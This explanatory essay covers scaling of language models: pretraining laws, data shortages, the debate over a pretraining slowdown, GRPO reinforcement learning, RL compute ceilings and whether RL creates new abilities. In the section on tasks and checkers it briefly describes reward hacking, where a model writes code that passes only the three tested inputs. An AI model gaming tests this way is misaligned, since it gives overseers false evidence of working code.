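Small improvements in accuracy per step also add up to large improvements on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and any error makes it fail, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish 36 percent of its attempts. At 98 percent per step it will finish 67 percent, and at 99.5 percent, 90 percent. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore show up as a sudden jump on one benchmark and as no change on another that is far too hard or too easy.

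### When text runs short

If text and parameters grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. A run of 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 58 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Developers who cannot find enough new text can repeat what they have, generate more, or select their training data more carefully.

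Repeating text on a small scale is already normal. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text and 1.24 through its main collection of web pages. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so D effectively means new text. In the example, training on the 1.37 trillion tokens a second time would lower the loss by 0.017 if repeated text were as good as new text, and by nothing if it were useless. The formula does not determine where the true value lies between these limits.

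Kaplan and colleagues did fit a law for limited data. They trained large models on datasets of different sizes and stopped each run when it no longer improved on text the model had not seen. Their smallest dataset had 22 million tokens, which a model gets through in about 42 steps at their usual batch size, so longer runs had to repeat it many times. The best loss followed this rule, in which D is the size of the dataset and D_c a fitted constant:

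L = (D_c/D)^0.095

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that cutting the training text to a tenth raises the best achievable loss by about 24 percent, however long the model trains. The paper also combined this rule with its rule for model size and found that a model 8 times larger needs roughly 5 times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, which means learning the training text too closely to do well on new text. These experiments used at most 23 billion tokens, so they are weak evidence about how a present-day model would respond to a second or third pass through trillions of tokens.

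Developers who are short of text can use compute to generate synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model of M parameters uses about 2M FLOP to write a token, and a model of N parameters uses about 6N to train on it. If the writer is ten times larger than the model in training, each new token takes 26N FLOP instead of 6N, more than four times as much. Developers can reduce this by reusing the text for several models. It is also unclear what to count as a model's training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data.

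Selecting better data also helps, at least to some extent. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work that found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text, which is another reason not to treat 20 to 1 as a constant.

### The dispute over a slowdown

In late 2024, headlines claimed that larger pretraining runs were no longer paying off. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to support this claim. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes an OpenAI engineer who says the company had to train the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. Yet many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse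 at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-5 followed that August. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not disclosed either figure. The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that with experiments included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

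Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The same article points out that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Sutskever's claim is partly about priorities, so it could be right even if larger runs still lower the loss exactly as the formula predicts.

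The main reply is that developers paused larger pretraining runs because they had found a cheaper way to improve their models. Epoch AI says developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The RL methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, for example, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. A company under pressure to release a better model quickly would choose to scale post-training, even if pretraining still worked as well as ever.

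Chips were scarce too. You's estimate is that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. OpenAI also needed GPUs for its users and its experiments. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but is on hold until the returns on reasoning slow down.

There is also some evidence that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its pretraining compute would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted the relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. Extended to ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, the trend predicted a score no higher than GPT-4.5's. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's models gain from compute at the same rate as Meta's, but Ruan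 and colleagues found that this rate differs between model families.

The economic explanation is convincing for GPT-5, but it does not explain xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people blame weaker training methods at xAI, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. If they are right, a developer can waste a lot of compute by scaling up before its methods are good enough.

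### Whether larger runs resumed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had new, larger models in the spring of 2026. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud as a new class of larger models, and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Spud "a new pre-train". AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5 and dates the end of its pretraining to late March. This suggests that developers had gone back to training larger base models, although neither article gives a parameter count or an amount of compute.

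Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI published the loss of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, on code it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the results as confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining is still improving. About two weeks later, Anthropic published its own curve, which begins with Claude 1 in 2023. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above the company's best released model on an internal measure of capability.

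These curves are strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining, but they don't show that larger runs caused the gains. OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, and loss can also fall because of better data, a better model design or more efficient training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who helped lead the 2020 work on scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used far less.

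If GPT-4 used about 10^25 FLOP, as Transformer's figures imply, then GPT-4.5 used roughly 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would then have needed no more compute than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Mythos could be an exception, since his statement covers only "most" models. In 2025, You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and none of the 2026 disclosures contradicts that.

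Outside estimates of training compute can't replace the missing figures. Epoch AI marks its estimates for several closed models as low-precision, and it inferred the one for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. Using an estimate inferred from scores to test whether more compute leads to better scores is circular.

### Pretraining and the four tests

Pretraining compute is an independent axis of scaling, since a developer can raise it by orders of magnitude without changing the amount of RL or the number of tokens the model writes per task. Model size and the amount of training text are only weakly independent of each other. Each can grow alone, but the benefit soon approaches a limit that depends on the other. It therefore makes more sense to count pretraining as one axis with two inputs than as two axes.

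Pretraining loss is also predictable, and some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured span more than seven orders of magnitude. But these trends are a much weaker guide to how a model will do on a particular task. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable models at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales to check the curve.

The result of the equal-budget test can change over time. Pretraining was the baseline for judging newer axes of scaling, but Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 and 2025, additional spending on RL produced larger gains than the same additional spending on pretraining. That advantage depended on developers spending little on RL at the time, and Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in post-training compute to last not much more than a year.

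Pretraining also uses up new text, occupies a large block of chips for months, and has a fixed cost regardless of how much the model is used. Synthetic data would make the supply of text less of a separate limit, because developers could use compute to generate more.

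## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Much of the published work on reasoning models uses a form of reinforcement learning (RL) called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it.

### One training step

A GRPO step has four parts:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
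2. An automatic checker scores each attempt, for example with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. This number is the attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters. Every token in an attempt becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

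Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If three of the four had been correct, each correct attempt would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, even though the attempts used just as much compute.

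The score applies to the whole attempt, so training also rewards any mistakes in an attempt that reaches the correct answer and penalises the good steps in one that doesn't. These misplaced rewards and penalties tend to average out over many attempts, which is one reason RL needs so many.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. For example, if the limit is 20 percent and a token in a good attempt had a probability of 10 percent when the model wrote it, GRPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 12 percent.

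Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. In typical runs from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 of 80 GPUs generated attempts and 16 updated the parameters. The generating GPUs would often be idle if they had to wait for each update, so in newer methods they keep generating with slightly outdated parameters.

### A curve with a ceiling

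Khatri and colleagues published a predictive formula for RL scaling in October 2025, so Patel's February 2026 remark that RL has no publicly known scaling law needs qualifying. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems held out for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model tried each held-out problem 16 times, and its pass rate was the share of correct attempts.

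They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and finally trained a single model for 100,000. This formula described the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches but never exceeds.
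- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness, which determines how quickly the model gets from a small part of the gain to most of it.

Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. For the standard ScaleRL recipe, the fitted ceiling was 0.61, the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.92. These values give the following shares of the total gain:

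| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 1,271 | 21% |
| 2,542 | 50% |
| 5,084 | 79% |
| 10,168 | 93% |
| 20,336 | 98% |

The last doubling of compute uses about 10,000 GPU-hours and adds only about 5 percent of the gain. A developer at that point would do better to look for ways to raise the maximum performance that training can reach.

Several changes did raise the ceiling. Increasing the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, and so did enlarging the batch from 768 to 2,048 attempts. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates also made a large difference. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in these ceilings, so the differences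 are probably real.

Other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. They included how the software averages over attempts, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. But whether a choice affects the ceiling or mainly the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. For example, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other parts of ScaleRL were in place, though it helped again with Scout.

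Short experiments can easily make the worse method look better. According to the formula, the standard recipe has achieved 79 percent of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the version with 32,000 tokens has achieved only 18 percent of its own. The 32,000-token version has the higher ceiling but looks worse at that stage, so a developer who compared only the current pass rates would probably drop it.

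Early results predicted later ones for the stable recipes. Khatri and colleagues predicted a ceiling of 0.645 from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. For Scout, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the results up to 45,000. Forecasting failed for less stable methods. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

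### How this differs from pretraining loss

Pretraining loss also has a limit, the E in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, but it approaches that limit much more slowly than a ScaleRL run approaches its ceiling. With the corrected constants, halving the loss above E takes about 50 times the compute. Near its ceiling, a ScaleRL run halves the remaining gap with 1.4 times the compute. The run goes from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain with about ten times the compute, whereas pretraining keeps producing small gains over many orders of magnitude of compute.

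Forecasts depend on the shape of the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to data from the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a final pass rate of 1.0, meaning the model would solve every problem on every attempt.

The ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems that the model went through repeatedly, not to RL as a whole. A developer can start a new curve with a larger model or new problems, although this costs more than extending the old run.

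It is also hard to tell from an early fit whether a ceiling is close. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a formula that has no ceiling, a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

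Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all the benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning. This test is harder than the one in the ScaleRL study, which forecast performance on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically, in a simplified model of RL, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range of compute.

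Their result makes the curves that developers publish difficult to interpret. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that performance on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, whether measured by the share of problems solved in one attempt or the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. It also reports that accuracy rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The straight line could mean that the ceiling is far away, or that Meta stopped before the curve began to bend.

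For RL outside language modelling, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds power laws linking training compute to the best model size, batch size and learning rate. These laws help a developer choose settings for a larger run, but they do not establish how much that run will improve a language model.

### Tasks, environments and checkers

RL needs a steady supply of tasks at the right level of difficulty. Problems that the model always solves teach it nothing, so ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model gets it right at least 90 percent of the time. Very hard problems are wasteful too, because if the model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, 85 percent of its groups of 16 attempts will contain no success. As the model improves, the developer has to keep finding harder tasks that the model can still sometimes solve.

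A task for an agent also needs an environment, the software in which the agent acts. To train an agent to fix bugs, for example, a developer needs a working copy of the program, the right tools, and tests that detect whether the bug is gone. These tests have to be reliable. If they check only three inputs, the model can earn the full reward by writing code that returns the right answers for those three and fails on everything else. Researchers call this reward hacking, and RL will reinforce it just as it would reinforce a real solution.

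Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, argues that developers will need far more of them. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare current RL with language modelling before GPT-3, when developers adapted each model to a narrow task and it did poorly on others. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that pick up new tasks quickly, as GPT-3 did after training on a broad range of text.

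One estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work. The estimate puts the compute for R1's RL stage at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Raising this a thousandfold, to about the pretraining budget of a frontier model, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the developer reused each problem as often as DeepSeek did. The estimate rounds this to 10,000 years and compares it to the human work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

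No company could write enough reinforcement learning tasks by hand, so one proposal is replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write software that behaves identically. A checker compares the model's version with the original. The internet has plenty of software to copy, and replicating long programs would train the model to follow instructions exactly and recover from its own mistakes.

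Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of an existing program. Their figure also depends on how many times the model attempts each problem. With ten times as many attempts, 600 years of tasks would be enough for the same compute, though the model might learn less from them. Mechanize has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and the post ends with an advertisement for engineers to build environments.

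Independent evidence supports the claim that narrow RL generalises unreliably. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all its other abilities. These results support the case against training on only a few kinds of task, but they do not establish that training on thousands of environments would produce general ability.

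Developers are already automating some of the work of building environments. The blog post *DeepSeek V3.2* reports that DeepSeek's system generated 1,827 environments for agent tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses earlier versions of its Composer model to set up and check environments for later ones, according to its post *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor also bases rewards on how users respond to the model, and can release an improved version several times a day. Users supply realistic tasks at no extra cost, but their reactions measure success less exactly than a test suite does.

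### How much information a reward contains

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that RL uses compute extremely inefficiently. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information a model can receive per token it processes in pretraining with how much it can receive per token it generates in RL.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pretraining. The amount falls as the model gets better at guessing the next token, and Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits per token for most of training.

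In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt, and it averages a full bit only on tasks it solves half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90 percent and 0.08 bits at 99 percent, so training a model from fairly reliable to very reliable takes a lot of compute.

| Source of learning | Information | Tokens | Bits per token |
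|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, after the early stage | About 3 bits | 1 | 3 |
| RL on a long reasoning problem | At most 1 bit | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| RL on a long agent task | At most 1 bit | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning (RL) provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of computing as pretraining does. The gap widens as the training tasks get longer. He suspects that this will make RL models less general, with deep skills in the areas developers chose and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. He points to DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, which could beat any human at Go but could not play noughts and crosses.

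He raises several objections himself. These figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb everything it receives. A developer can also give partial credit, so that an attempt returns more than one bit. Some bits are also much more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment.

The last objection is probably the most important. After pretraining, a model may already know several ways to approach a problem, and choosing the best of three takes only about 1.6 bits. RL could then produce a large improvement from very little information, which would fit the view that it mostly brings out existing abilities. It would be much less suited to teaching many new facts. If so, Ord's calculation is correct, but the amount of information is the wrong measure of what RL contributes, at least for skills that the base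 model almost has.

Partial credit is a more practical answer, especially for long tasks. An agent that works for a million tokens could receive a score for each completed part instead of one at the end. But each score needs a reliable check, so the developer saves compute but does more work on the environment. Khatri and colleagues list denser rewards as a topic for future work.

Ord also argues from measured returns. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 10,000, but they do not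 answer the argument about information.

Ord and Mechanize agree that RL on a narrow set of tasks gives narrow results, but they differ on whether a wider variety of tasks would solve the problem. Mechanize, like Amodei, expects that variety to do for RL what a broad sample of the internet did for pretraining. Ord's argument suggests that getting the same breadth would take far more compute, because each environment gives the model so little information.

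### What developers have disclosed about RL compute

The available figures suggest that RL grew from a small addition to a major part of training in about a year, though they cover only a few models. Khatri and colleagues collected the figures for the first three models in the table from the developers' publications.

| Model | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute |
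| OpenAI's o3 | RL | More than 10 times as much as for o1 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | RL | A similar increase over Grok 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RL after pretraining | More than 10% of pretraining compute |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | All post-training | More than the pretraining compute of its base model |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | RL and other additional training | 85% of total compute |

A tenfold increase in RL compute could leave RL with a small or large share of the total, depending on the starting point. If o1's RL used 1 percent of its pretraining compute, o3's RL used a little over 10 percent of that same amount. If o1's RL used 10 percent, o3's used more than the full amount. Ord thinks the starting point was very low, which would explain how developers could make such large increases.

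Cursor's Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.5 are the clearest public cases of post-training using more compute than pretraining. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company used 20 times as much RL as for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and coding performance kept rising on its internal benchmark. But Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A company that gets its base model from another developer can put most of its own compute into post-training, so Cursor's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute may be a poor guide to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

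The 85 percent for Composer 2.5 also includes more than RL. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built the previous version from the same base model by continuing pretraining on a code-heavy data mix before starting large-scale RL.

### How RL does on the four tests

RL passes the independence test fairly well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, a 33-fold range, and it still fit when they continued to 100,000 without changing the base model. RL is harder to separate from inference compute, because models often learn to write longer answers during RL. Experimenters have to limit the length of the answers to measure what the training itself contributes. Meta penalises thinking time because longer answers cost more to serve, and reports that Muse Spark learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens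 before it began to write longer solutions again.

Returns from RL are predictable when a run is extended by a small factor. Published forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two or three, on tasks similar to the training problems, whereas some pretraining trends cover more than seven orders of magnitude. Nobody has published evidence that the results of a small RL run can be used to predict those of a run a thousand times larger.

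Whether RL is the best use of a given budget depends on how much the developer has already spent on it. Epoch AI estimated that RL was the better investment in 2024 and 2025, when RL budgets were still small. Extending a run that has already made 98 percent of its possible gain adds little. In the ScaleRL study, the larger Scout model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, but this comparison leaves out Scout's additional pretraining compute. If Ord's estimate is roughly right, increasing RL compute also improves performance much less than increasing inference compute by the same factor, although the developer pays for RL once and for inference on every task.

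RL's claim to be a separate axis is strongest on the fourth test, because it needs environments and reliable checkers, which pretraining does not. Automated generation may make environments easy to produce, but checking will probably remain difficult for work without a clear right answer. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that models trained to copy software would necessarily become good at high-level management.

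## How pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other

A developer can raise RL compute a hundredfold without changing pretraining, but the return on that compute should depend on the pretraining that came before it. RL can only reward attempts that the model makes, and pretraining largely determines what those attempts are. Khatri and colleagues could not measure this dependence because they fitted each RL curve to a fixed base model, and Hoffmann and colleagues studied pretraining without RL.

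### A joint law from chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both kinds of training in small language models that play chess. Chess keeps such an experiment affordable, since small models can play reasonably well and software can check every move. The models write moves as tokens and went through three stages:

1. In pretraining, they learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. There were ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters.
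2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they imitated worked solutions to puzzles. Each solution listed several ways the game might continue, which served as a chain of thought, and then gave the best one.
3. In RL, they solved puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. This formula describes the results:

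R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the score after RL, measured as pass@1, the share of puzzles the model solves with a single attempt. The fit uses puzzles of intermediate difficulty.
- L is the pretraining loss on human games the model has not seen.
- C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP.
- f(L) is the score the model reaches when C_RL equals C_ref, because the second term is then zero. The fitted version is f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85L).
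- g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N.

Pretraining therefore enters the formula twice. Its loss sets the level of the RL curve, and lowering that loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the score given by f from 24 to 43 percent. Across the 36 runs, ranking the models by pretraining loss or by score at the reference amount of RL compute gave almost the same order (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99).

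Models pretrained on more tokens also had steeper slopes, gaining more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, with a correlation of 0.84. This is likely because better-trained models solve hard puzzles more often, so fewer of their attempts are wasted. But part of the pattern may come from the S-shape of RL curves. A weak model near the flat start of its curve has a low slope, and so does a strong model near its ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models were close to their ceilings and had low slopes despite extensive pretraining.

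The ceiling also depended on pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough for their ceilings to be estimated. These ranged from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

### Dividing one budget

Shen and colleagues combined this law with a Chinchilla-type formula refitted to chess and searched for the best split of a total budget between pretraining and RL. The optimal RL share rose with the budget, from about 20 percent where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28 percent where a 680-million-parameter model did. The measured runs followed the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share among the best results rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew.

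Suppose a 680-million-parameter model is trained with 10^20 FLOP, ignoring the small amount used for SFT. Pretraining takes about 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. RL takes 10N per token of the model's attempts, because it adds 2N to generate the token and 2N to run a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far. If RL gets 28 percent of the compute, the budget covers 17.6 billion pretraining tokens and 4.1 billion tokens of attempts.

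The paper omits some constants needed to compare this split with others, so the table uses the published f and two assumptions. The first is that the loss after 17.6 billion tokens is 0.466, of which 0.020 comes from limited data and shrinks as T^(−0.679), using the exponent fitted for chess. The second is that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points. These values were chosen to put the best split near 28 percent, and the table shows why other splits score lower.

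| RL share | Pretraining tokens | Tokens in RL attempts | f(L), in points | RL term, in points | Predicted pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.3 billion | 0.7 billion | 37.2 | −6.5 | 30.7% |
| 28% | 17.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 35.7 | −2.8 | 32.9% |
| 50% | 12.3 billion | 7.4 billion | 33.4 | −1.5 | 31.9% |
| 75% | 6.1 billion | 11.0 billion | 28.0 | −0.6 | 27.4% |

The RL term is negative because every row uses less RL compute than the reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. Increasing the RL share from 5 to 28 percent multiplies RL compute by 5.6 and removes only a quarter of the pretraining tokens, so it raises the score. Going from 50 to 75 percent multiplies RL compute by only 1.5 and halves the pretraining tokens. Any share between 20 and 35 percent gives nearly the same score in this example, and Shen and colleagues also found that the score changes little near the optimum.

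The rising RL share is better supported than the exact figures of 20 and 28 percent. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 points, similar to the difference between the first two rows of the table. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from smaller models, the typical error was nearly 5 points.

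A frontier developer also cannot use the law to decide how much compute to use for RL. The law is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the part of each RL curve before the curve levels off, so with enough RL compute it would predict scores above 100 percent. The largest compute budget in the search was 10^21 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4.5 probably used. Chess also requires no knowledge of the world, and its answers can be checked exactly, unlike many of the tasks people give language models.

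In the one check outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text, then ran SFT and RL from 14 checkpoints (copies of the model saved between 10 and 200 billion tokens). Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and more pretraining tokens predicted a steeper slope. The check supports both relationships, but it used only one model size, so it does not support the advice on dividing a budget.

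### Why pass@1 and pass@k disagree

How much a developer should spend on each stage also depends on what RL does to a model. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, any new abilities have to come from pretraining. If RL can create abilities, it could keep adding to capability after gains from pretraining slow down. Researchers who disagree about whether RL creates abilities often rely on different measures.

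Pass@1 is the chance of success with one attempt, averaged over all problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, but its pass@128 is 99.9 percent, because 128 attempts almost always include a success. After RL, the model has a 90 percent chance on six of the problems and no chance on the other four. Pass@1 rises to 54 percent, and pass@128 falls to 60 percent. The model is now far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four problems that it used to solve occasionally.

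When k is large, a problem that the model solves in 5 percent of attempts counts almost as much toward pass@k as one it solves in 90 percent. Pass@k is therefore good for finding out which problems a model can solve at all, but it is a poor measure of how well the model serves a user who cannot check 128 answers.

### Whether RL creates abilities

The best-known evidence that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate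 training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A base model might reach some correct answers by luck, especially in mathematics, where the checker tests only the final number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems the base model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by the RL model, though they tested this on only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

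Other researchers found abilities after RL that the original model did not seem to have. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, an RL method from Liu and colleagues that extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. But Sun, Cao and colleagues object that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and why.

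In their own experiment, Sun and colleagues used a programming language they had invented, based on an old puzzle game, so the model could not have seen the language in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which improved the programs but almost never produced a complete solution. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

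This is strong evidence that RL can do more than improve skills a user would already have noticed. It does not prove that the original model had no chance of success, because about 12,800 failures (128 attempts at each of 100 test problems) are compatible with a success rate of up to roughly 1 in 4,000. But a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so if any chance above zero counts as an existing ability, RL could never create one. It is more useful to ask how rare a success can be before RL fails to find it, and partial credit let RL find much rarer ones.

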